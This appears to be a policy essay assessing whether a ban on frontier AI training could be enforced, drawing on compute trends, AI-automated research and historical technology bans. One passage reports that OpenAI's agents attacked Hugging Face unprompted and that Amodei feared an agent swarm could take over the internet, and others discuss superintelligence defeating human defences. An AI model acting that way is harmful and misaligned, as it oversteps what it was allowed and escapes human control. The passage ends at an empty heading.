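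None of them reliably finds small experiments. Scher cites research by Barnett, who found that developers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to devise about half of the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep twice that many H100s unregistered. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so secret researchers would often need more chips to find out which of their discoveries were worth using.

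MIRI thinks restrictions are feasible largely because so few people can do this research. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate. Counting only the technical staff of frontier companies would give a few thousand, while counting every software engineer would give tens of millions. Governments could keep track of tens of thousands of people, and might notice if the best of them disappeared into a secret programme.

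Most researchers would also obey the law. If Anyone Builds It guesses that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Scher's informal guess is that criminal penalties would cut the total effort that goes into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If annual progress, measured in factors of ten, slowed in proportion, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take much longer:

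| Remaining effort | If the old rate was threefold | If the old rate was sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 21 years | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 420 years | 110 years |

This is probably too optimistic, because many researchers now duplicate each other's work, so a tenth of them could make more than a tenth of the progress. But even imperfect research restrictions can be very valuable, because cutting effort to a tenth could make a ban last for decades instead of a few years.

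### When AI does the research

The argument based on there being few researchers assumes that people do most of the work, which became less true in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, after an 11-week investigation in which evaluators studied internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

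The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the evaluators analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold when they include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

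A separate calculation also suggests a large effect. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) concluded that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, each researcher's output had more than doubled. In a simple economic model where coding and other tasks each count for half of research, eight times as much code with no change in other tasks multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

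Publicly available models show the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. The limit was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

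This weakens MIRI's argument considerably. If a ban cut research effort to 10% and AI doubled the output of the people who carried on, total effort would rise to 20%, and the ban would last half as long. If AI made them ten times as productive, the restrictions would gain no time. Governments could watch the few thousand best researchers and still miss a less talented group with a capable model and some hidden chips. Scher acknowledges this problem and says that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power.

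Computing power may still hold such a project back. Economists describe the feedback from automated research with a number called the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far would double the efficiency of AI, the returns are 1. If they are greater than 1, AI systems that improve AI could produce faster and faster progress. Some estimates are below 1 and others are above it. Epoch AI's Ho thinks such acceleration is less likely than these estimates suggest, because many new methods help only in larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's results would put full self-improvement less than a year away.

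Both could be right about different situations. Anthropic can test its models' ideas in enormous data centres, whereas a secret group with 16 chips cannot. A ban that kept large clusters under inspection would therefore slow automated research too, but not stop it.

Automation would also make some checks easier, because a government can record everything an AI system does without violating the system's privacy or civil rights in the way it would violate a person's. Scher suggests scanning the work that models do for signs of forbidden research, or letting chips run only approved models. But these checks work only on monitored chips. Scher also suggests stopping developers from making models that are good at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data. This would have been much more useful a few years ago, before companies sold models that write code well.

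### Does it end with a police state?

Critics of a ban object that falling compute requirements would force governments to monitor ordinary people's computers. A good gaming graphics card can do perhaps a fifth as much work as an H100. In the earlier example, one such card with enough memory could train the dangerous model in a year after about ten years if the compute needed fell threefold annually, or five years if it fell tenfold annually. To prevent that, a government would need to know what people were doing on their home computers or confiscate the powerful ones.

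It would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose that a country had 100 million home computers powerful enough for the forbidden work, that 100 of them were doing it, and that an automatic test caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. The test would flag about 100,000 innocent owners, or 1,000 for every guilty one. If inspectors applied the same test to the 500 or so data centres above 10 megawatts, they would probably flag none by mistake.

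Science would suffer as well, because it is hard to predict which research will be dangerous, and cautious officials would probably block a lot of harmless work. Some of Scher's 28 measures are also very intrusive. Officials could review research plans before work starts and results before publication, install monitoring software on researchers' computers, make them work in secure rooms without their phones, and question them with lie detectors. Scanning what models are used for would mean reading the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, although AI companies already search their users' conversations for some kinds of misuse. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to repress opponents and suppress legitimate research.

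Advocates reply that an early halt would need much less intrusion. *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "By acting soon." As long as training takes large data centres full of specialised chips, governments can control those and leave laptops alone. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* compares such a ban to controls on nuclear weapons technology, which hardly affect most people's lives. It suggests that meaningful AI development on a laptop might be possible in ten years, but only if governments allow chips and algorithms to keep improving.

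This is a good reply for computers. Inspecting a few hundred data centres is far less oppressive than inspecting millions of homes, and the table of remaining effort shows how research restrictions could postpone the need for home inspections. An early halt would mean surveillance of tens of thousands of researchers instead of millions of computer owners, but the researchers' freedom matters too. The reply also gets weaker every year. *If Anyone Builds It* said in 2025 that a halt was already harder, more expensive and more dangerous than it would have been in 2020 or 2023, and AI has since taken over much of the research.

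The advocates do not claim that a limited ban could last indefinitely. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and guesses that a permanent one would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities." MIRI would use the time a limited ban provides to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely. That might take decades. If the restrictions could not last that long, governments would have to choose between much harsher surveillance and giving up the ban.

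### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should not rely on keeping powerful AI scarce, an approach they call nonproliferation. They say that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that governments would need increasingly draconian measures to stop more people from getting powerful AI. If a model leaked or a rival learned to train one, a society that had depended on scarcity would have few other defences. Nonproliferation would also concentrate the market, so a flaw in one popular model could affect a huge number of users at once.

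They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents, whoever has the technology. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Governments could help hospitals and power companies repair their software faster, and could make it harder to buy the materials for a biological weapon.

Their criticism is strongest for abilities that many developers will soon have, such as finding flaws in software. A ban on new training would do little about open-weight models that can already do this, so governments need defences against them with or without a ban. Resilience is a less convincing substitute for preventing superintelligence, because it assumes that people can detect the damage, limit it and recover. That assumption is reasonable if people remain in control of advanced AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. MIRI expects a superintelligence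 to defeat any defences people had prepared, leaving no chance of recovery.

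## What earlier bans on technology show

No government has yet tried to halt frontier AI training in general, so both sides argue from what happened with other technologies. Advocates of a ban point out that few countries have nuclear weapons, while critics point to bans that failed to stop everyone. This section covers nuclear weapons, biological weapons, bitcoin mining, the editing of human embryos, and encryption software. For each, it helps to ask whether governments were willing and able to enforce the ban, what continued despite it, and how anyone found out.

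### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear powers, then four, might reach ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, as Gard recounts in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012). SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, counts nine, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them. We can't credit nonproliferation with the whole difference, because not everyone was as pessimistic as Kennedy. An American intelligence estimate from June 1963, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

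The countries that tried to get the bomb are a better guide. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, leaving nine countries with them. Most countries that considered the bomb gave it up, but more than half of those that launched a programme succeeded. Even excluding the five that had tested a bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five of the remaining twelve got one.

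The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that it lacked effective verification, and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. Controlling materials helped more, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that governments couldn't keep the general principles of the bomb secret but could restrict materials and key components. He adds that nonproliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes a market in which suppliers compete to sell nuclear technology and "thwarters", mainly the two superpowers, block the sales.

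In South Korea, for example, the military ruler Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear bomb programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. According to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), the programme came to light because South Korea had to buy equipment abroad. It was negotiating to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Korean officials said the plant was for research, until an American diplomat pointed out that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs.

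The United States pressed Seoul to cancel its French contract. Canada would sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified the treaty, and France was willing to lose the contract if its company was compensated. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the programme that December, according to a CIA document described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

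Taiwan took much longer to stop. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes American confrontations with Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up all work on extracting plutonium, but inspectors found suspicious activity within months, and in 1978 an American team saw signs of secret uranium enrichment. The CIA also recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research institute. *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (Cheung) reports that one of them, deputy director Chang Hsien-yi, passed on crucial intelligence before defecting in January 1988. American officials then found a forbidden laboratory and made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its research reactor.

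These are good precedents for stopping a small country that depends on imported chips. They apply less well to China, because both governments relied on the United States for protection. Taiwan's premier complained that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and China would not accept such treatment.

### Iran: prevention or delay?

Iran didn't depend on American protection, and its opponents have used sabotage and bombing as well as sanctions. Around the end of 2009, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

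In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the attack, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026. A second campaign, which began in February 2026, had not changed the estimate by May, partly because American forces had concentrated on other targets.

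The estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon if it decided to. Iran denies wanting one, and American agencies think it stopped designing a warhead in 2003. Iran's lack of a known nuclear weapon in late 2026 therefore doesn't show that the bombing prevented it from building one.

The main obstacle to preventing an Iranian bomb is the uranium Iran had already enriched. Just before the first attack, it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts about 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment Iran could make about ten bombs. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location, as EconoTimes reports in *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

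The bombing also ended inspections at the damaged sites. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimates a much longer delay of three to five years, though he agrees that the uranium remains. He may be counting the time to rebuild the whole programme rather than to make a single bomb. Israel has also killed leading Iranian scientists. The former inspector David Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", so Iran may need longer than the American agencies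 think.

A 2015 agreement gained a similar amount of time without bombing. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted inspections. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors found that Iran was complying, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits.

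On present evidence, force has delayed but not prevented an Iranian bomb. Force would probably be less effective against a large AI project, because a stolen or hidden copy of a model's weights is much easier to move than 440 kilograms of uranium, and its owner can duplicate it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox.

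The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims' movements and showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

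Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors. The Soviet government had been breaking the convention for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, fled to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. American and British experts visited some of the civilian sites from 1991, but Russia never opened its main military sites.

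The Soviet leaders did not want to comply, and the other members had no way to catch them. The case also shows the risk of relying on informants, since a police state kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years.

A data centre with 100,000 chips is much easier to recognise from outside than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. An AI treaty would also provide for inspections, as MIRI's draft does. The Soviet case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on unverified promises than against a verified ban.

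### Bitcoin mining in China

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a ban on computing. The government was determined to enforce it and had strong domestic powers, but some miners still evaded the ban.

China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in 2019 and about 44% in May 2021. After the June crackdown, its reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Its share was slightly lower in January 2022, at 21.11%, but the world total had grown, so China's mining power rose by about 30% between September and January.

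The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners stopped and then restarted on this scale within a month. Their figures come from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and miners can hide their location by connecting through another country. The researchers think many Chinese miners probably carried on in secret throughout the summer. The same weakness in the data makes Germany and Ireland appear to have a combined 5% of the world's mining, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either.

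The miners who stayed used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites. Others moved abroad. The computing power used for mining worldwide fell by more than half after the crackdown but had almost fully recovered by December, and the United States became the largest host.

This suggests that a strict limit on small training runs would be hard to enforce, because cheats could carry them out at similar sites, but it is less worrying for a ban on the largest runs. Mining's recovery abroad also shows why a national halt is not enough. Beijing may still have been satisfied with removing the large mines, since it wanted to save energy and reduce financial risk, and a little illegal mining doesn't defeat either aim.

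### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. China's guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. He needed only a small team, ordinary laboratory equipment and willing parents.

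A journalist, not the authorities, discovered the work in a public register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then released videos about it and presented it at a conference in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans but not reported them.

After the news came out, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and nobody has announced another such birth.

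The prohibition seems to have held well since 2018, but it has faced little pressure. Most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing. Sandberg makes a similar point about human cloning, where bans appear to have succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants it. Demand for embryo editing may be growing, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to develop it. A secret edit might also go undetected, because the child would look like any other.

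### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon because US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Software for ordinary foreign customers could generally use keys of at most 40 bits.

The fixed 40-bit limit on keys in exported encryption software was meant to let intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but it also let other people break them. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher tried enough of them on borrowed computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. By early 1997 a Berkeley student could break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

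The software also spread abroad despite the export rules. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's code as books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild it. The breach could be detected without inspections because anyone could download the program.

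Foreign companies had their own cryptographers, and by 1999 firms in 35 other countries were making more than 800 encryption products. American companies complained that they were losing sales, judges began to treat computer code as protected speech, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect credit cards. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. It had become less willing to keep them, mainly because they had already failed to stop encryption from spreading abroad.

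*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI with cryptography because both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses, and it suggests that controls on the two might be similar. The comparison still works well for published algorithms and open-weight models, but less well for frontier training, which requires large clusters of specialized chips. Phil Zimmermann needed only a personal computer to write the encryption program PGP.

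### Technologies nobody pursued

Some technologies went undeveloped without a formal ban. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects "resisted technological temptations", cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

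- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments.
- Some countries gave up nuclear power worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with the thousands of lives a year that cleaner energy might have saved.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the committees that approve medical research are very cautious.

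The page also lists possible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Critics can object that such lists count lack of demand as restraint. *The Futility of Prohibition* argues that technologies often go unused because there is little demand for them, and that prohibitions rarely last. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and airships lost their passengers to aeroplanes. Maas accepts that the reasons were mixed, but warns that there may be more cases of restraint than we know of, because people forget weapons that nobody built or assume afterwards that they could never have worked.

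The three cases show that people will give up large benefits, but none closely resembles AI. No company can charge the world for cooling the planet, and a country that closes its nuclear reactors can burn gas or build wind farms instead. A company that stops training AI, however, gives up profits that a competitor may then collect.

### What made the bans hold

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or have strong incentives to get it. The five cases fit this fairly well:

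| | Scarce material or part | Visible sites | Low private profit | Shared fear | Did the ban hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Partly | Not in the Soviet Union |
| Bitcoin mining | Partly | Only large ones | No | No | Partly |
| Embryo editing | No | No | So far | Partly | Mostly, with one known breach |
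| Encryption | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI training in 2026 | Yes | Mostly | No | Growing | Not yet tried |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its need for scarce materials. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre thinks chips could be even easier to control than uranium, since manufacturers can build security features into them, though these features are not yet ready to resist a hostile state.

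The minimum amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics and has hardly changed since the 1940s, but the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A ban on frontier AI might therefore resemble uranium controls at first but eventually become as hard to enforce as controls on encryption.

Of the differences between AI and technologies that governments restrained in the past, private profit is the biggest obstacle to stopping AI. No company could sell atomic bombs to the public, so governments had only each other to restrain. AI companies earn billions from each generation of models on the way to superintelligence. AI also meets neither of the conditions that Maas notes made past restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to completion with nothing profitable along the way, or a single institution in charge of the technology.

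But useful civilian industries can also make a ban easier to enforce. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that nuclear power gives a country more technical ability to build a bomb, but also draws attention to any secret weapons programme and makes sanctions more costly. Similarly, a country with a large AI industry would be better able to run a covert project, but would also have more foreign suppliers, customers and investors to lose.

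Fear of nuclear weapons grew out of Hiroshima and the tests that followed. If Anyone Builds It concedes that people associate AI with harmless tools like ChatGPT, "at least for now", and argues that the main obstacle is that they don't understand the threat. That may be right, but a demonstration as clear as Hiroshima could come too late if it involved a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

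Another difference is that the superpowers kept their own bombs while stopping other countries from getting them. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something that many of their leaders hope will be decisive. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the lesson that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. MIRI's treaty would stop both countries at once, but it would leave American companies with more chips and better models.

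### When one breach is too many

Most of these bans could be useful without being perfect. China could tolerate some secret bitcoin mines, and three edited children did not endanger the rest of humanity. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers. But if advocates of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, a single successful project anywhere could be fatal.

That sets a much higher standard. Suppose that 17 countries launched secret superintelligence projects, as many as launched nuclear programmes, and that a ban had a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. This would be a far better record than nonproliferation has achieved. But the chance of stopping all 17 would be only

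0.9^17 ≈ 17%

The ban would need about a 99.4% chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90% chance of stopping all of them. Fewer attempts would make this easier, and a coalition that discouraged countries from starting would help more than one that was only good at catching them.

The historical record also leaves out any breach that nobody discovered. If Pasechnik and Alibek had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might look far more successful than it was. The number of known violations is therefore a minimum, and the undiscovered ones would be the best evidence of how well a state can hide a violation.

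Efforts to control nuclear weapons have mostly aimed to stop countries from copying a weapon that already existed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier, because the first developer has no design to copy and cannot be sure of the benefits. This favours a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. But the Manhattan Project was also the first of its kind, and the US government still funded it because it feared falling behind Germany.

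Countries might also have less to gain from cheating on a ban on superintelligence. A country that secretly builds a nuclear bomb gains protection from its enemies, but if MIRI is right, building a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. Leaders who believed this would have much less reason to cheat than Park Chung-hee did, so the nuclear record may overstate how likely they are to break a ban. It would still be a fair guide to leaders who signed a treaty but privately expected to keep a superintelligence under control.

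## Winning and keeping political support

A government that wants to stop superintelligence needs enough support to halt development, accept the downsides and keep the halt in place under later leaders. In December 2026, many Americans are worried about AI, and some of the people who build it want to slow down. But very few people in power want a ban.

### What the public wants

In late September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, about a quarter said it was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The share who said it was too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so Republicans may have been almost evenly split on whether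 it was too fast.

About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Most adults therefore don't give high priority to competing with China, Donald Trump's main argument against slowing down, though it matters more to Republicans.

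These answers show much less support for a ban than they might seem to. People who say that AI is developing too fast could want anything from a 60-day wait between models to the closure of every large data centre. Most adults also called economic growth highly important. Respondents can tell a pollster that they want both growth and human control, but a legislator voting on a ban may have to choose between them.

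In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, almost two-thirds of American adults said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. However, respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and the institute had an interest in the result.

How much voters would lose under a ban depends on its design. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so most users would lose only improvements they had never seen. The Sanders-Casar bill might take away models people already use at work, and they would notice that at once.

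Low trust in politicians is another obstacle. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, more than trusted either one. People who distrust the government's handling of AI may not want to let it inspect and close companies. Some people have given up, such as Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. He told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

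### Congress after the midterms

The Sanders-Casar bill has some supporters inside the industry it would restrict. Fortune names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. Scholz thought the most likely result of the present course was an "existential catastrophe for humanity."

Others who share the sponsors' fears have not gone as far. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. That is far less than a ban, but a ban that included China would also need inspections.

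When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, Republicans controlled Congress and could not agree even on much weaker AI rules. Democrats won both houses in November, and from January 2027 they will decide which bills get hearings and which executives have to testify, so a ban will probably get more attention than it did in 2026.

A ban would be hard to pass in the United States. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 to override a presidential veto. A party with 53 seats would need seven votes from the other side to end a filibuster and 14 to override a veto. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a ban before then needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Waiting until 2029 would make the ban harder to enforce, because training AI models keeps getting cheaper.

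Democrats are not united behind a ban either. Fortune mentions two possible presidential candidates: Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both proposals would let companies train larger models if they followed the rules.

The parties have some room to cooperate. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, attended the same September conference on AI as Sanders. But members of a broad coalition can agree that AI companies have too much power and still disagree about what to do. Data centres were prominent in several major races before the midterms. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its electricity use, for instance, may be content if the company builds it in another state, where it can train the same model.

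### The White House

Trump has said that he wants to win the AI race. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that week he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

A week later, industry leaders met at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called it "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

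On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026) while protecting Americans' interests. It has four members, led by Jay Clayton (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). It has 120 days to report, so until about 1 February 2027 if the count started with the announcement. It could recommend stricter safety rules, but a ban would be a surprising recommendation from a body with this task.

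Trump says he opposes a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. A well-verified agreement could remove that reason, but he also believes that the winner of the race wins everything, which would be a reason to race even if China stopped. The United States has at least started talking to China about accidents. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

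### The companies ask for limits

The industry's position changed greatly during 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI development. Amodei signed it, along with company co-founders and chief scientists, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to prepare to slow development, a much smaller request than an immediate halt.

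Critics quickly answered that the signatories were naive about China and that the companies could stop the work themselves. The second objection is a fair one to raise against a company whose leaders say the work is dangerous. But a company that stopped alone would leave its competitors free to continue, and companies that agreed to stop together might violate antitrust law. A company can therefore consistently ask the government to restrain everyone while being unwilling to stop alone.

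On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His first post had 172 million views when Mok reproduced it (*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026). The warning spread widely, though many who saw it may have disagreed or scrolled past.

That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to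 teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models are useful for this research, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In an essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. *Hey Dario* (2026), in which the conservative Washington Free Beacon mocked the essay, also lists leaders at Google's AI division as supporters.

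In November Amodei called for broader government powers over AI than he had in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and for a power to block the release of models. In his November essay, he proposed letting the government also block training and internal use if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", and letting a regulator substantially extend his proposed 60-to-90-day wait between models.

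Amodei still opposes a general pause, but a government with these powers would have much of what it needs to impose one at home. It would have evaluators inside every frontier company and legal authority to stop a training run, and companies would have to assess the risks of each new model. An official who thought every run unacceptably dangerous could block them all, subject to any procedure the law required. So the industry is considerably more supportive of giving governments these powers than of using them to halt development.

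### Is it regulatory capture?

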